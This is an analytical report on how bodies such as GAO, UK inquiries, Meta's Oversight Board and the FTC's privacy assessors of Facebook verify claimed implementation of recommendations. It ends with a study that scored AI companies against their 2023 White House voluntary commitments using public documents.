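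GAO sometimes acknowledges that its public totals are incomplete. Its 2026 report on recommendations to Congress lists 277 that were open on 9 April, and GAO adds in an endnote that some others were not public, without giving their number. A count of secret recommendations by status would probably do little to help an adversary, and it would let the public see whether agencies neglect them more than public ones.

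### UK inquiries without follow-up

The UK's public inquiries, which investigate disasters and scandals, have lacked even a basic system for following up their recommendations. An inquiry ceases to exist once it reports, so it can't ask the government what happened next. In September 2024 the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee found no systematic monitoring of the recommendations that the government had accepted, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*. An earlier Lords committee had made 33 recommendations in 2014 and the government accepted 19, but the 2024 committee could identify only one that the government had implemented, 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* reports. That one created a central Inquiries Unit, which one of the 2024 committee's own expert witnesses didn't know existed.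 The committee proposed that a new parliamentary committee should monitor accepted recommendations. In February 2025 the government conceded that there had too often been "insufficient transparency and accountability" for implementing them, and the committee's chair said that the government had agreed with all the principal recommendations. But the government left Parliament to arrange the monitoring, and in April the Lords were still asking how far the promised work had advanced. In June 2025 the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) reported that the government had still not implemented most of the 26 recommendations from 2014 that the committee had repeated.

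## Meta's Oversight Board: a grade for claims the company did not prove

The Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts should stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three, created the Board in 2020 and pays for it, but no law gives the Board power over Meta. Users who disagree with one of Meta's decisions can appeal to the Board, which takes very few cases. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

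Meta has agreed to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or to how Meta applies them. Meta may refuse a recommendation, but it has promised to reply publicly within 60 days. On policy, the Board has little more power than the NTSB, which can only make recommendations and publish grades for the responses. But the Board has a grade that the NTSB and GAO lack, for a recipient that says it has carried out a recommendation but offers no proof.

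*Burden of Proof* (2024), by Board staff members Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, explains the grading as a source of lessons for regulators who will have to audit social media companies. Much of the paper concerns data the staff failed to get.

### From recording agreement to asking for proof

In its first year, the Board noted only whether Meta said it would carry out a recommendation. It had no way to judge how much Meta then did, whether Meta had understood the request, or what would count as proof.

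Even the record of which recommendations Meta accepted could mislead. In a 2021 case about a supposed COVID-19 cure, the Board asked Meta to report on its overall enforcement of its rules during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, which is a narrower subject. Someone counting accepted recommendations could have included this one. The two sides later cleared up the misunderstanding in conversation. Shiffman and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to written-only communication, a recommendation that combined several requests, and the failure to state what success would look like.

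In July 2021 the Board created a committee to follow up on its recommendations, and it hired a data team to support the work. The Board now grades each of Meta's replies on three tests: whether Meta addressed every part of the recommendation, gave a concrete timeline, and committed to concrete action. A reply that passes all three is "Comprehensive", one that passes two is "Somewhat Comprehensive", and anything less is "Not Comprehensive". The Board regrades the reply after each update, counting everything Meta has supplied so far, so Meta can raise a poor grade by filling the gaps. As of December 2023, 53% of first replies had earned the middle grade because they lacked a timeline. The staff are fairly sympathetic about this, since a single change may involve several product teams that can't settle on dates within 60 days.

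Meta can get a good grade for a reply even when it disagrees with the Oversight Board. In its tracker for January 2023, the Board gave a grade of "comprehensive" to a reply in which Meta refused to publish its list of dangerous organisations and individuals. That grade seems to conflict with the test about committing to action, unless the Board counted Meta's earlier work on whether the idea was feasible.

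### Seven statuses for implementation

The Board grades implementation separately, using the seven statuses listed in its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. The table below gives the results on 11 December 2023, when the Board had issued 242 recommendations, and on 18 August 2025, when it had issued 317. A recommendation counts as closed once Meta has finished the work or refused it and will give no more updates. The percentages for 2025 are calculated from the Board's counts and don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

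| Status | What it means | Share of closed items, Dec 2023 | Number, Aug 2025 | Share of closed items, Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated through published information | Meta has published enough for the Board to confirm completion | 26% | 60 | 27% |
| Partial implementation demonstrated through published information | Meta has shown that it did a central part, but it missed something important or did it differently | 15% | 47 | 21% |
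| Meta reported implementation, or described it as work Meta already does, without publishing proof | The Board has only Meta's word | 29% | 47 | 21% |
| Declined after feasibility assessment | Meta studied the idea, refused, and explained why | 7% | 12 | 5% |
| Omitted, declined or reframed | Meta ignored the request, refused it, or changed it so much that its work would no longer fulfil it | 23% | 60 | 27% |
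| Progress reported | Meta has committed to the work but has not published enough to confirm it | Open | 89 | Open |
| Awaiting first response | Meta has not replied yet | Open | Not listed | Open |

In December 2023 about two-thirds of the board's recommendations, roughly 160, were closed. For 70% of these, Meta said that it had at least partly done what the board asked or was already doing it. It had no published evidence for about four in ten of these claims (29 of the 70 percentage points). By August 2025 the proportion had fallen to about three in ten, because the number of claims with proof of full or partial implementation had risen from about 65 to 107, while the number without proof had barely changed, from about 46 to 47.

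The Board has a separate status for claims that Meta has not proved. Without it, the Board would have to credit Meta with work that nobody outside the company had seen or, as Wang and colleagues did, give it a zero for work it may have done. Because Meta may have done some of the unproven work, its true completion rate may be well above the proven rate. The separate status also gives Meta a reason to publish evidence, which can improve its grade.

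One weakness is that the status covers both recommendations Meta says it carried out and those it says it was already following, which amounts to denying that they were needed. In the January 2023 tracker, nine of the first 13 recommendations from the case about Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook have this status. One of the nine told Facebook to resist pressure from governments to silence their political opponents, and Meta replied that it already did. It is hard to think of a document that would prove this, so an unproven claim may be partly the fault of whoever wrote the recommendation.

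### Why changes to rules are easier to verify

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer, and an automated system removed it under the rules on nudity. The Board overturned the removal and made several recommendations. One was to revise Instagram's guidelines to say that users may show nipples to raise awareness of breast cancer. Meta changed the text, and the Board could read it, so the Board classed the recommendation as proven to be implemented. Another was to improve the automated detection of images with text on them, so that it stopped flagging posts like this one. Meta said it was implementing that fully too, but in January 2023 the Board still classed it as a claim without proof.

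The totals for December 2023 show a similar pattern. Recommendations about the text of Meta's policies made up 51% of those with proof of full or partial implementation and 28% of those in progress. Recommendations about enforcement, meaning how Meta applies its policies, made up 29% and 47%. These shares are not success rates for either kind of change. Enforcement changes also take longer because they depend on the schedules of several connected products. But even a finished enforcement change usually leaves nothing for the public to see, so the Board has to ask Meta for internal data. Similarly, outsiders can check a promise to publish a safety framework more easily than a promise to limit access to model weights.

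### Negotiating for the breast cancer data

To find out whether the better detection had worked, the Board first asked Meta how far wrongful flags under the nudity policy had fallen. As an alternative, it asked for the precision of the classifier, the software that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule.

Meta offered a different number. It said that over 30 days in 2023, the improvements had sent to human review 2,500 posts that the system would otherwise have removed automatically. It volunteered that a new classifier for health content had done the same for another 1,000 posts. It also told the Board in confidence what kinds of improvement it had made.

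This is decent evidence that Meta changed something, but it doesn't show how much difference the change made. The Board asked how many posts about breast cancer Meta had removed in total, and would have settled for a figure covering only Brazil or only posts in Portuguese, but it didn't get one. If the old system was wrongly removing 5,000 such posts a month, then sending 2,500 to a reviewer would be a large improvement. If it was wrongly removing 250,000, then 2,500 would be only 1% of them. A human reviewer could also have removed some of the 2,500.

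Meta had made both changes in July 2021, but its data retention rules prevented it from adding up the results since then. A company that expects someone to check its work later needs to save a baseline before it starts. Shiffman and colleagues point out that companies often adopt such rules to comply with the law, so the gap needn't be a sign of bad faith.

The staff distinguish implementation data, such as internal documents or screenshots, from impact data, such as error rates. In this case the Board asked about impact but mostly received evidence of implementation.

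### Meta's reasons for withholding data

Meta often cites privacy and security when it hesitates to share data. At other times it doesn't track what the Board wants, or can't measure it accurately enough.

The effort needed to produce evidence can also matter, as it did in a 2021 case about Indigenous art. A user posted a picture referring to the discovery of unmarked graves at a residential school for Indigenous children in Canada, and Meta mistook it for hate speech. The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it applied the exceptions to its hate speech policy that protect art and expression about human rights violations. Meta answered that it had no separate categories for these exceptions and no ready sample of permitted posts, and that experts would have to label each post by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it gave the Board a precision figure for hate speech as a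 whole, which it called "consistently very high". A system can score well overall and still make frequent mistakes about a small group, so the figure didn't show how accurately Meta applied the exceptions. The staff concluded that Meta had declined to give a small community the attention the Board wanted. Meta's objection about the work involved is plausible, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what data the company has.

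The Board can occasionally check a company claim itself. In January 2023 it told Meta to allow "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan literally meaning "death to Khamenei", in the context of protests in Iran, and to lift penalties on users whose posts it had wrongly removed. Meta said it had done so but gave no evidence. The Board's staff used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for searching public posts, to compare collections of posts from before and after the decision. They found nearly 30% more posts on Instagram after the decision and no significant difference on Facebook.

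The Instagram result is weaker than it sounds. The later collection contained only 102 posts, and the staff assumed that Meta had restored any post that appeared only in that collection. They warned that they couldn't confidently attribute the whole increase to restored posts. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years published in December 2025, omits that caution and says that Meta's policy change led to a 29% increase.

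### Stating the measure in advance

After early misunderstandings with Meta, the Board began to limit each recommendation to one change and to state what evidence would complete it. In the Iran case, it said it would consider the recommendation implemented when Meta disclosed how much content it had restored and how many accounts this affected. Meta didn't disclose the figures, but any reader could compare its reply with the stated measure and see what was missing.

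A later dispute concerned CrowdTangle itself, which Meta replaced with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to let researchers who had used CrowdTangle into the new tool within three weeks of applying. It wanted a complete list of these former users showing how long each had waited, with at least 75% admitted within the three weeks. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing its privacy programme. It described a new application portal and marked the recommendation "Complete". Privacy may be a reason to withhold the names, but Meta could have reported the waiting times without them.

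The Board also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers, civil society groups and journalists with access could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta pointed to user feedback and a public log of improvements, mentioned no survey, and marked this recommendation "Complete" as well. Both recommendations show why it helps to state in advance how success will be measured. Meta's descriptions of its work sound reasonable on their own, and a reader can see what is missing only by comparing them with what the Board asked for.

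Some of the measures require evidence the public won't see. In one recommendation about posts with several images, the Board says it will be satisfied when Meta shares internal documentation about what its moderators can see. The public would then depend on the Board's reading of that document, as it depends on GAO's reading of classified files.

Meeting a measure once also doesn't show that the change lasted. In 2021 the Board recommended that Facebook tell users when a single word or phrase caused a removal, so that they could repost without it. Meta instead warned some users before they posted. In October 2023 it reported that over 12 weeks it had sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and that users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time. Yet in a recommendation that Meta answered in February 2026, the Board asked for a comparable feature and allowed for the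 possibility that the original was "no longer in effect". The Board apparently didn't know whether a change it had counted among its successes was still in place.

### Meta's labels beside the Board's

Meta keeps its own record, *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), which uses different definitions. Meta assigns each recommendation a commitment level (implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, or no further action) and then one of three statuses.

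| Meta's status | Meta's definition | Board statuses that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Full or partial implementation in line with Meta's response to the recommendation | Proven, partly proven, claimed without proof, or reframed |
| In progress | Work continues and Meta will give further updates | Progress reported |
| No further updates | Meta will not implement the recommendation, or says it already does what it asks | Declined, omitted, or claimed without proof |

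Meta judges completion by what it promised in its response, while the Board judges it by what the recommendation asked for. If Meta promises half of what the Board asked for and delivers that half, it can record the work as complete. Meta's label "No further updates" covers both refusals and claims that the work was already under way, so readers have to check the commitment level to tell them apart.

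Meta's account of its response and the Board's assessment can contradict each other. In the breast cancer case, the Board also asked that users be able to appeal to a human when an automated system removes a post for nudity. The January 2023 tracker lists Meta's response as "Implemented fully", but the Board classed the recommendation as declined after a feasibility assessment. Someone who read only Meta's entry would think users had gained this right of appeal.

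### What the headline percentages count

The headline figure in the Oversight Board's annual report is that 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations are implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. The counts in the same report come to 77%, and the report doesn't explain the difference. By the Board's own grades, only 34% had proof of full or partial implementation, and 19% had proof of full implementation.

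The five-year review says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The August 2025 count would put the figure at 49% even if every unproven claim in it were true. To reach 75% by December, Meta would have had to finish more than 80 other recommendations in under four months. More likely, the Board counted work in progress as finished, which its own scale is meant to prevent. The Board is more careful about individual cases in the review. For example, Meta told the Board in June 2025 that it had created a framework for protecting elections, but the Board says it has not seen the framework in use or been able to assess whether it works.

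Meta's headline figure is higher still. The company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share it has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, at 80%. That figure therefore includes recommendations Meta has only promised to consider. The Board and Meta both look better when the percentage is high, so the counts for each status are a safer guide than either headline figure.

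### Dependence on Meta's money and data

Meta pays the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back committed money if it dislikes a decision, but it can still decide how much to give next. In May 2026 it committed another $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Sources quoted in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that.

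Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's development, thinks the arrangement weakens it. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, she says the funding "limits their willingness to push back", because many members would rather not give up the pay. The Board's conduct gives her some support. When Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and ended US fact-checking in January 2025, without warning the Board, the Board welcomed the new approach to fact-checking. But that April it rebuked Meta for making the changes hastily. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a public statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)). The grades are also some evidence of independence, since a Board that only wanted to please Meta would be unlikely to publish a list of claims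 that Meta hadn't proved.

The Board's dependence on Meta's data is harder to fix. The Oversight Board acknowledges in its five-year review that it relies on Meta's cooperation and never gets as much access as it would like. Meta says on its page about the Board's impact that most assessments use Meta's internal data, and that the Board does some independently with Meta's research tools. So even when the Board grades a recommendation as proven, it has usually examined material Meta chose to provide, not the systems themselves. GAO can go to court for an agency's records, but if Meta withholds its data, the Board can only leave the claim marked unproven.

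## Facebook's privacy assessments: an outside assessor and a blacked-out report

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has long had an outside checker besides the Oversight Board. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the company to hire an independent assessor of its privacy practices. The assessor worked inside the company and checked a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment. Even so, its first three reports found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although data on up to 87 million users was harvested during the periods they covered. The FTC removed most of the evidence for that conclusion from the copies it released.

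### The order of 2012

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. One charge was that an app a user installed could also obtain information the user's friends had chosen to share only with friends. Facebook settled without admitting it had broken the law. When a member of the public asked for a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek one for the original conduct. It added that Facebook could face civil penalties if it violated the settlement order.

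The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. Each assessment had to list Facebook's privacy controls and explain why they suited the company's size and activities and how they met the order's requirements. The assessor also had to certify that the controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

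Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment but could keep later ones until the FTC asked for them. For three years after each assessment, the FTC could also demand the materials it was based on, and for five years it could demand any document that called Facebook's compliance into question. But the order's section on records didn't require Facebook to hand over such a document unasked.

### How PwC tested Facebook's claims

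Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In April 2013, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that PwC's 13-person team had spent 15 weeks at Facebook's headquarters, held more than 65 meetings and examined written policies and samples of data.

Facebook's managers first wrote a list of assertions about the privacy programme, each backed by specific controls. By 2015 there were nine assertions and 61 controls. One assertion was that the company had a programme to make employees aware of privacy, and one measure Facebook described was training that every new employee had to complete within 30 days. PwC then tested the controls by questioning staff, watching them work and inspecting documents. For the training, an assessor might check when a sample of new employees had finished it. Finally, PwC gave its opinion on whether the controls were working.

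Each time, PwC's opinion was that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". In the 2017 report, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, PwC said in the same sentence that it based this opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC therefore judged Facebook against criteria that Facebook had written. An accountant could fairly reply that this is a standard kind of engagement and that the FTC approved PwC.

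The order also required the assessor to explain why the controls were appropriate. In the readable part of the 2013 report, PwC explained that Facebook's managers based their criteria on the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, but this explanation doesn't include PwC's own judgment of those criteria. PwC may have said more in the pages the FTC removed.

### When the data was taken

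On 16 March 2018 Facebook disclosed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on its users. The data came from a personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people used the app, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group whose complaints had helped prompt the FTC's case. The app also collected data about their friends, bringing the total to as many as 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on.

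Most early coverage, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018), compared these events with PwC's report for 2015 to 2017, the latest at the time. But the app collected the data in 2014, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), so the collection fell in the period covered by the previous report.

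| PwC's report | Period covered | Events in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15 August 2012 to 11 February 2013 | None known |
| 2015 | 12 February 2013 to 11 February 2015 | The quiz app collected users' and friends' data |
| 2017 | 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 | Facebook restricted apps' access to friends' data; its executives learned of the misuse in December 2015 |

EPIC says in one place that the collection lasted from 2014 to 2016, which would put it in the periods covered by both later reports. On either set of dates, the 2015 report covers the time when the controls on apps failed to stop Kogan. The question about the 2017 report is whether Facebook told its assessor what it had discovered. CBS News found no answer in the released text, and PwC declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times.

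### How a control can pass its test and still fail

Facebook asserted that it disclosed personal information to outside developers only for stated purposes and with users' "implicit or explicit consent". If Facebook treated a default privacy setting as implicit consent, the assertion could be true even of people who had never heard of the quiz but whose friends had taken it.

The 2015 and 2017 reports also say that Facebook required developers to agree to its policies. An assessor can test that control by checking that developers accepted the terms, and Kogan's acceptance would have counted as a pass regardless of what he did with the data afterwards.

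Facebook also described controls meant to detect misuse of its platform. The two examples in the 2013 report are user complaints and a search for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither is likely to catch a developer who copies data to another company, because the affected users don't know about it and the app can still have a working link. PwC could therefore have found that Facebook handled every complaint promptly without learning anything about such transfers.

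For a stronger test, an assessor could have built an app that broke the rules, used it to collect data from dummy accounts, and waited to see whether Facebook noticed. PwC may have done something like this, but doesn't list it among its methods in the readable text. Even this test probably wouldn't show what happens to data once it is on a developer's own servers, which Facebook could inspect only with the developer's cooperation.

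### The FTC's questions about acquired companies

The FTC did notice one limit in PwC's work. In June 2015 it wrote to Facebook that PwC had excluded "any independently operated affiliates", and that the report "does not demonstrate whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". It asked that PwC verify in detail how far the assessment covered each company Facebook had bought during the period.

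Facebook (2015) replied in July that the order limited the assessment to Facebook's own practices, although it said it considered how every acquisition affected privacy. PwC wrote a separate letter to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it. PwC confirmed that it had excluded acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It also offered to speak directly to the FTC's staff.

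The FTC asked much the same question about the 2017 report. This time PwC replied in two short paragraphs. It said that it had read Facebook's answer, that the answer matched the controls described in the report, and that it had tested those controls. According to EPIC, which obtained the letters, the FTC accepted the replies in both years without further inquiry.

The order allowed the FTC to demand PwC's working materials, and it is hard to see why the agency settled for a letter sent through Facebook, the company being assessed. But better answers would probably not have exposed Cambridge Analytica, because the questions were about companies Facebook had bought, and Kogan was an outside developer.

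### What the public could read

Facebook sent the FTC two versions of the 2013 report, one complete and one with passages removed. The report's cover states that the report contains trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and claims protection under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request records from a federal agency. PwC and Facebook also asked the FTC to notify them before giving the contents to anyone else, so that they could object.

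The copy the FTC released in June 2013 has 79 numbered pages. The FTC removed everything except page markings and the codes for the legal exemptions from 58 of them, or 73%. Those 58 pages are the whole section on controls, tests and results (pages 21 to 76) and two pages on how PwC approached the work.

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2017) devotes 30 of its 54 pages to the corresponding section, and the Los Angeles Times reported that more than half the document was fully redacted. The public could read Facebook's description of its programme and PwC's favourable opinion, but not the tests that were supposed to support that opinion.

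In 2013 Facebook defended the secrecy mainly by arguing that hackers could exploit details of the programme's strengths and limitations, and that competitors could copy its development processes or PwC's testing methods. Neither reason justifies hiding the number of controls that passed. Facebook was also willing to publish detail that reflected well on it. The readable pages describe an annual month of simulated attacks in which employees who report a threat win Facebook-branded merchandise.

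EPIC requested the full reports on 20 March 2018, four days after Facebook's disclosure, and sued the FTC a month later. The FTC released reprocessed copies of all three reports in June and hundreds of pages of correspondence, including the letters about acquisitions, that autumn. But dozens of pages of the reports were still blank when Brody (2019) described them the following April in *Facebook Files Lawsuit to Stop the Release of Reports*. Facebook joined the case in August 2019 to defend the redactions. By November EPIC and the FTC were arguing about legal fees, and in June 2020 the case ended in an agreed dismissal. EPIC's list of filings includes no ruling on whether the redactions were lawful.

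### A new test for commercial secrets

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and any "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else. The law doesn't define "confidential". From 1974, courts generally decided whether information was confidential by considering the effects of releasing it. If a company had been required to supply the information, the agency usually had to show that release was likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position.

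EPIC planned to rely on that test. Its lawyer Alan Butler told Brody in April 2019 that the group could argue the FTC had failed to show "competitive harm". The FTC would then have had to explain, for example, how a competitor could profit from learning that Facebook had failed a test of its staff training.

Two months later, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm by six votes to three. The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in through the food stamp programme. Information is "confidential", the Court held, at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary. The dissenting justices would have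 required some genuine harm to the owner.

The new test depends mainly on how the owner treats the information, whereas the old one depended on the effects of releasing it. This favors a company like Facebook, which routinely keeps its internal controls private and had marked the pages "highly confidential". Under a 2016 amendment to the Act, agencies may still withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Lawyers disagree about how much of the old test this preserves. On the redacted pages, the FTC also cited a section of its own statute worded much like Exemption 4.

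One argument for secrecy is that companies share more with the government when they trust it not to publish what they send. This concern is reasonable when the government depends on their goodwill, but it applies less to Facebook, which had to obtain the assessments even if they would be made public. The decision came while Facebook's request to join EPIC's lawsuit was pending. The decision must have weakened EPIC's position, but the filings don't show that the case ended because of it.

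### The 2019 settlement and Protiviti's report

In July 2019 the US government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the complaint alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and outsiders' access to it, and had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. PwC had endorsed that programme three times. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether the FTC or PwC was right about the programme. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

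Under the settlement, the assessor must now base its assessments on its own fact-gathering and sampling (FTC, 2019). Facebook must give the assessor its written privacy reviews of new products, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has no control over the assessor. He must certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The new order's sections on the privacy programme and its assessment name WhatsApp as well as Facebook, so the review must include at least one company that Facebook acquired.

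The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these rules, covering the six months to April 2021. In its cover letter, Protiviti wrote that it "did not primarily rely on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". Its conclusions were more critical than PwC's. In the summary of its 230-page report, Protiviti called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but said that its "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial additional work and investment (quoted in Swift, 2021, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

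The public can't find out what the gaps were, because the FTC removed the explanation of them before it gave the report to MLex, the news service Swift writes for. The FTC also removed Protiviti's method for testing whether outside apps could do only what Facebook's rules allowed, the control most relevant to Cambridge Analytica. It even removed how many documents Protiviti had reviewed and how many people it had interviewed. Facebook had volunteered comparable figures about PwC's work in 2013, so it is hard to believe that such numbers are commercially sensitive.

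Meta said that the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from the company and the assessor, and that this was standard practice. But the company was free to describe the results in its own words. Its chief privacy officer for product, Protti (2021), wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of its approach to privacy. That may be true, since Protiviti also reported meaningful progress, but readers can't weigh the improvements against the gaps.

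### A wrong conclusion and a hidden one

The FTC had PwC's complete reports and the right to demand the materials behind them, so redaction doesn't explain why the reports failed to alert it. Publishing every page might still have helped a researcher who studied apps spot what the FTC's staff overlooked. But the weak examples of how Facebook detected misuse had been in the public copy since June 2013, five years before the scandal. A better test and an assessor less dependent on its client's list of controls would have been the more direct remedy.

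Redaction prevented outsiders from working out what had gone wrong. Butler wondered whether the hidden pages contained something that explained Facebook's later scandals, or whether the audits were at fault. EPIC criticised the 2017 report for not mentioning that Facebook had restricted access to friends' data in 2015, but EPIC had only the redacted copy, and PwC may have discussed the change in the hidden pages. PwC may have tested the wrong things, tested the right things badly, or relied on a company that withheld what it knew. Each problem would call for a different reform, and the released text doesn't show which occurred.

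Protiviti's assessment appears to have avoided PwC's failure but left the public no better informed. The reviewers that AI companies pledged to admit in 2026 could produce the same result if only the companies and a regulator see their findings. A critical report can still be useful when its only outside reader has the power to act on it. When the FTC proposed tightening Facebook's order again in May 2023, it cited gaps the assessor had found. Meta contested the FTC's power to do so, and by January 2025 the agency had issued a decision about its authority to modify the order, according to the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

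## The White House commitments of 2023, scored from public documents

PwC examined Facebook from the inside, but the public saw almost none of its evidence. In contrast, the researchers who scored AI companies on their promises to the White House used only public documents and published a reason for every score. Their scores therefore measure what each company has shown the public.

### Eight promises and no monitoring

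In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The table below summarises the commitments. The last two columns, taken from the preprint by Wang and colleagues, show how many yes-or-no tests they applied to each commitment and the companies' average score.

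| Commitment | What the companies promised | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights against thieves and insiders | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
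| Watermarking and provenance | Let users tell whether sound or images came from AI | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other harms | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

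The text is three pages long. At first it covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the Biden White House changed this to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House promised to keep reminding them of their responsibilities, but it created no procedure for monitoring what they did or reporting it to the public.

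### From three pages to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues first divided the text of the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt that a company either satisfies or doesn't. For example, they split one sentence of the seventh commitment into four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. They then scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all.

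They then collected evidence up to 31 December 2024. They searched the companies' blog posts, technical reports and policies by hand. They also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, about each company on each indicator and read the documents it linked to. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, reasoning that the comparison would be fairer if each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

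Two members of the research team scored all 480 pairs separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The team calls 75.6% substantial agreement. But roughly half of the final scores are ones, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, and 75.6% is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, and it refined its criteria during scoring.

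The preprint describes no stage at which a company could see its draft scores and point out a document the scorers had missed, as an agency can when GAO sends it a draft report. A company can still contest a published score, because the preprint lists the reason for each one and usually the source.

### Who scored well, and for what

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or 4 of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before. The conference paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, and the preprint gives 52%, but these differences don't affect the argument.

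The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because Forum membership was enough to pass two of the information-sharing tests. Those two tests are worth 6.7 percentage points, so most of the nearly 34-point gap must come from something else. The scorers suspect that the business practices of the early signatories, which include all six members, fit the commitments better.

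Default passes raised the average for watermarking. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so the scorers passed them on all four tests. Inflection earned 4 of its 11 points this way. Without those tests, it would have 7 out of 26, or 27% instead of 37%. Public reporting also counts for more than third-party reporting because it has seven tests rather than two. When the preprint weights every commitment equally, the overall average falls to 48%.

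### One test worked through

The promise about model weights includes limiting access to "those whose job function requires it". A company passes under the scorers' criteria if it restricts access to authorised staff who need it for their role, and if the restriction applies specifically to the weights rather than to data or code.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a one, citing a 2024 company post about securing its research infrastructure. In the post, OpenAI describes AccessManager, a service it built to control which staff can use sensitive resources, including model weights. That meets both parts of the criterion well enough, but the evidence is OpenAI's own description, which nobody outside the company has verified. The scorers didn't need to see AccessManager at work or learn how many people it lets through, so OpenAI could approve nearly every request and still keep the point.

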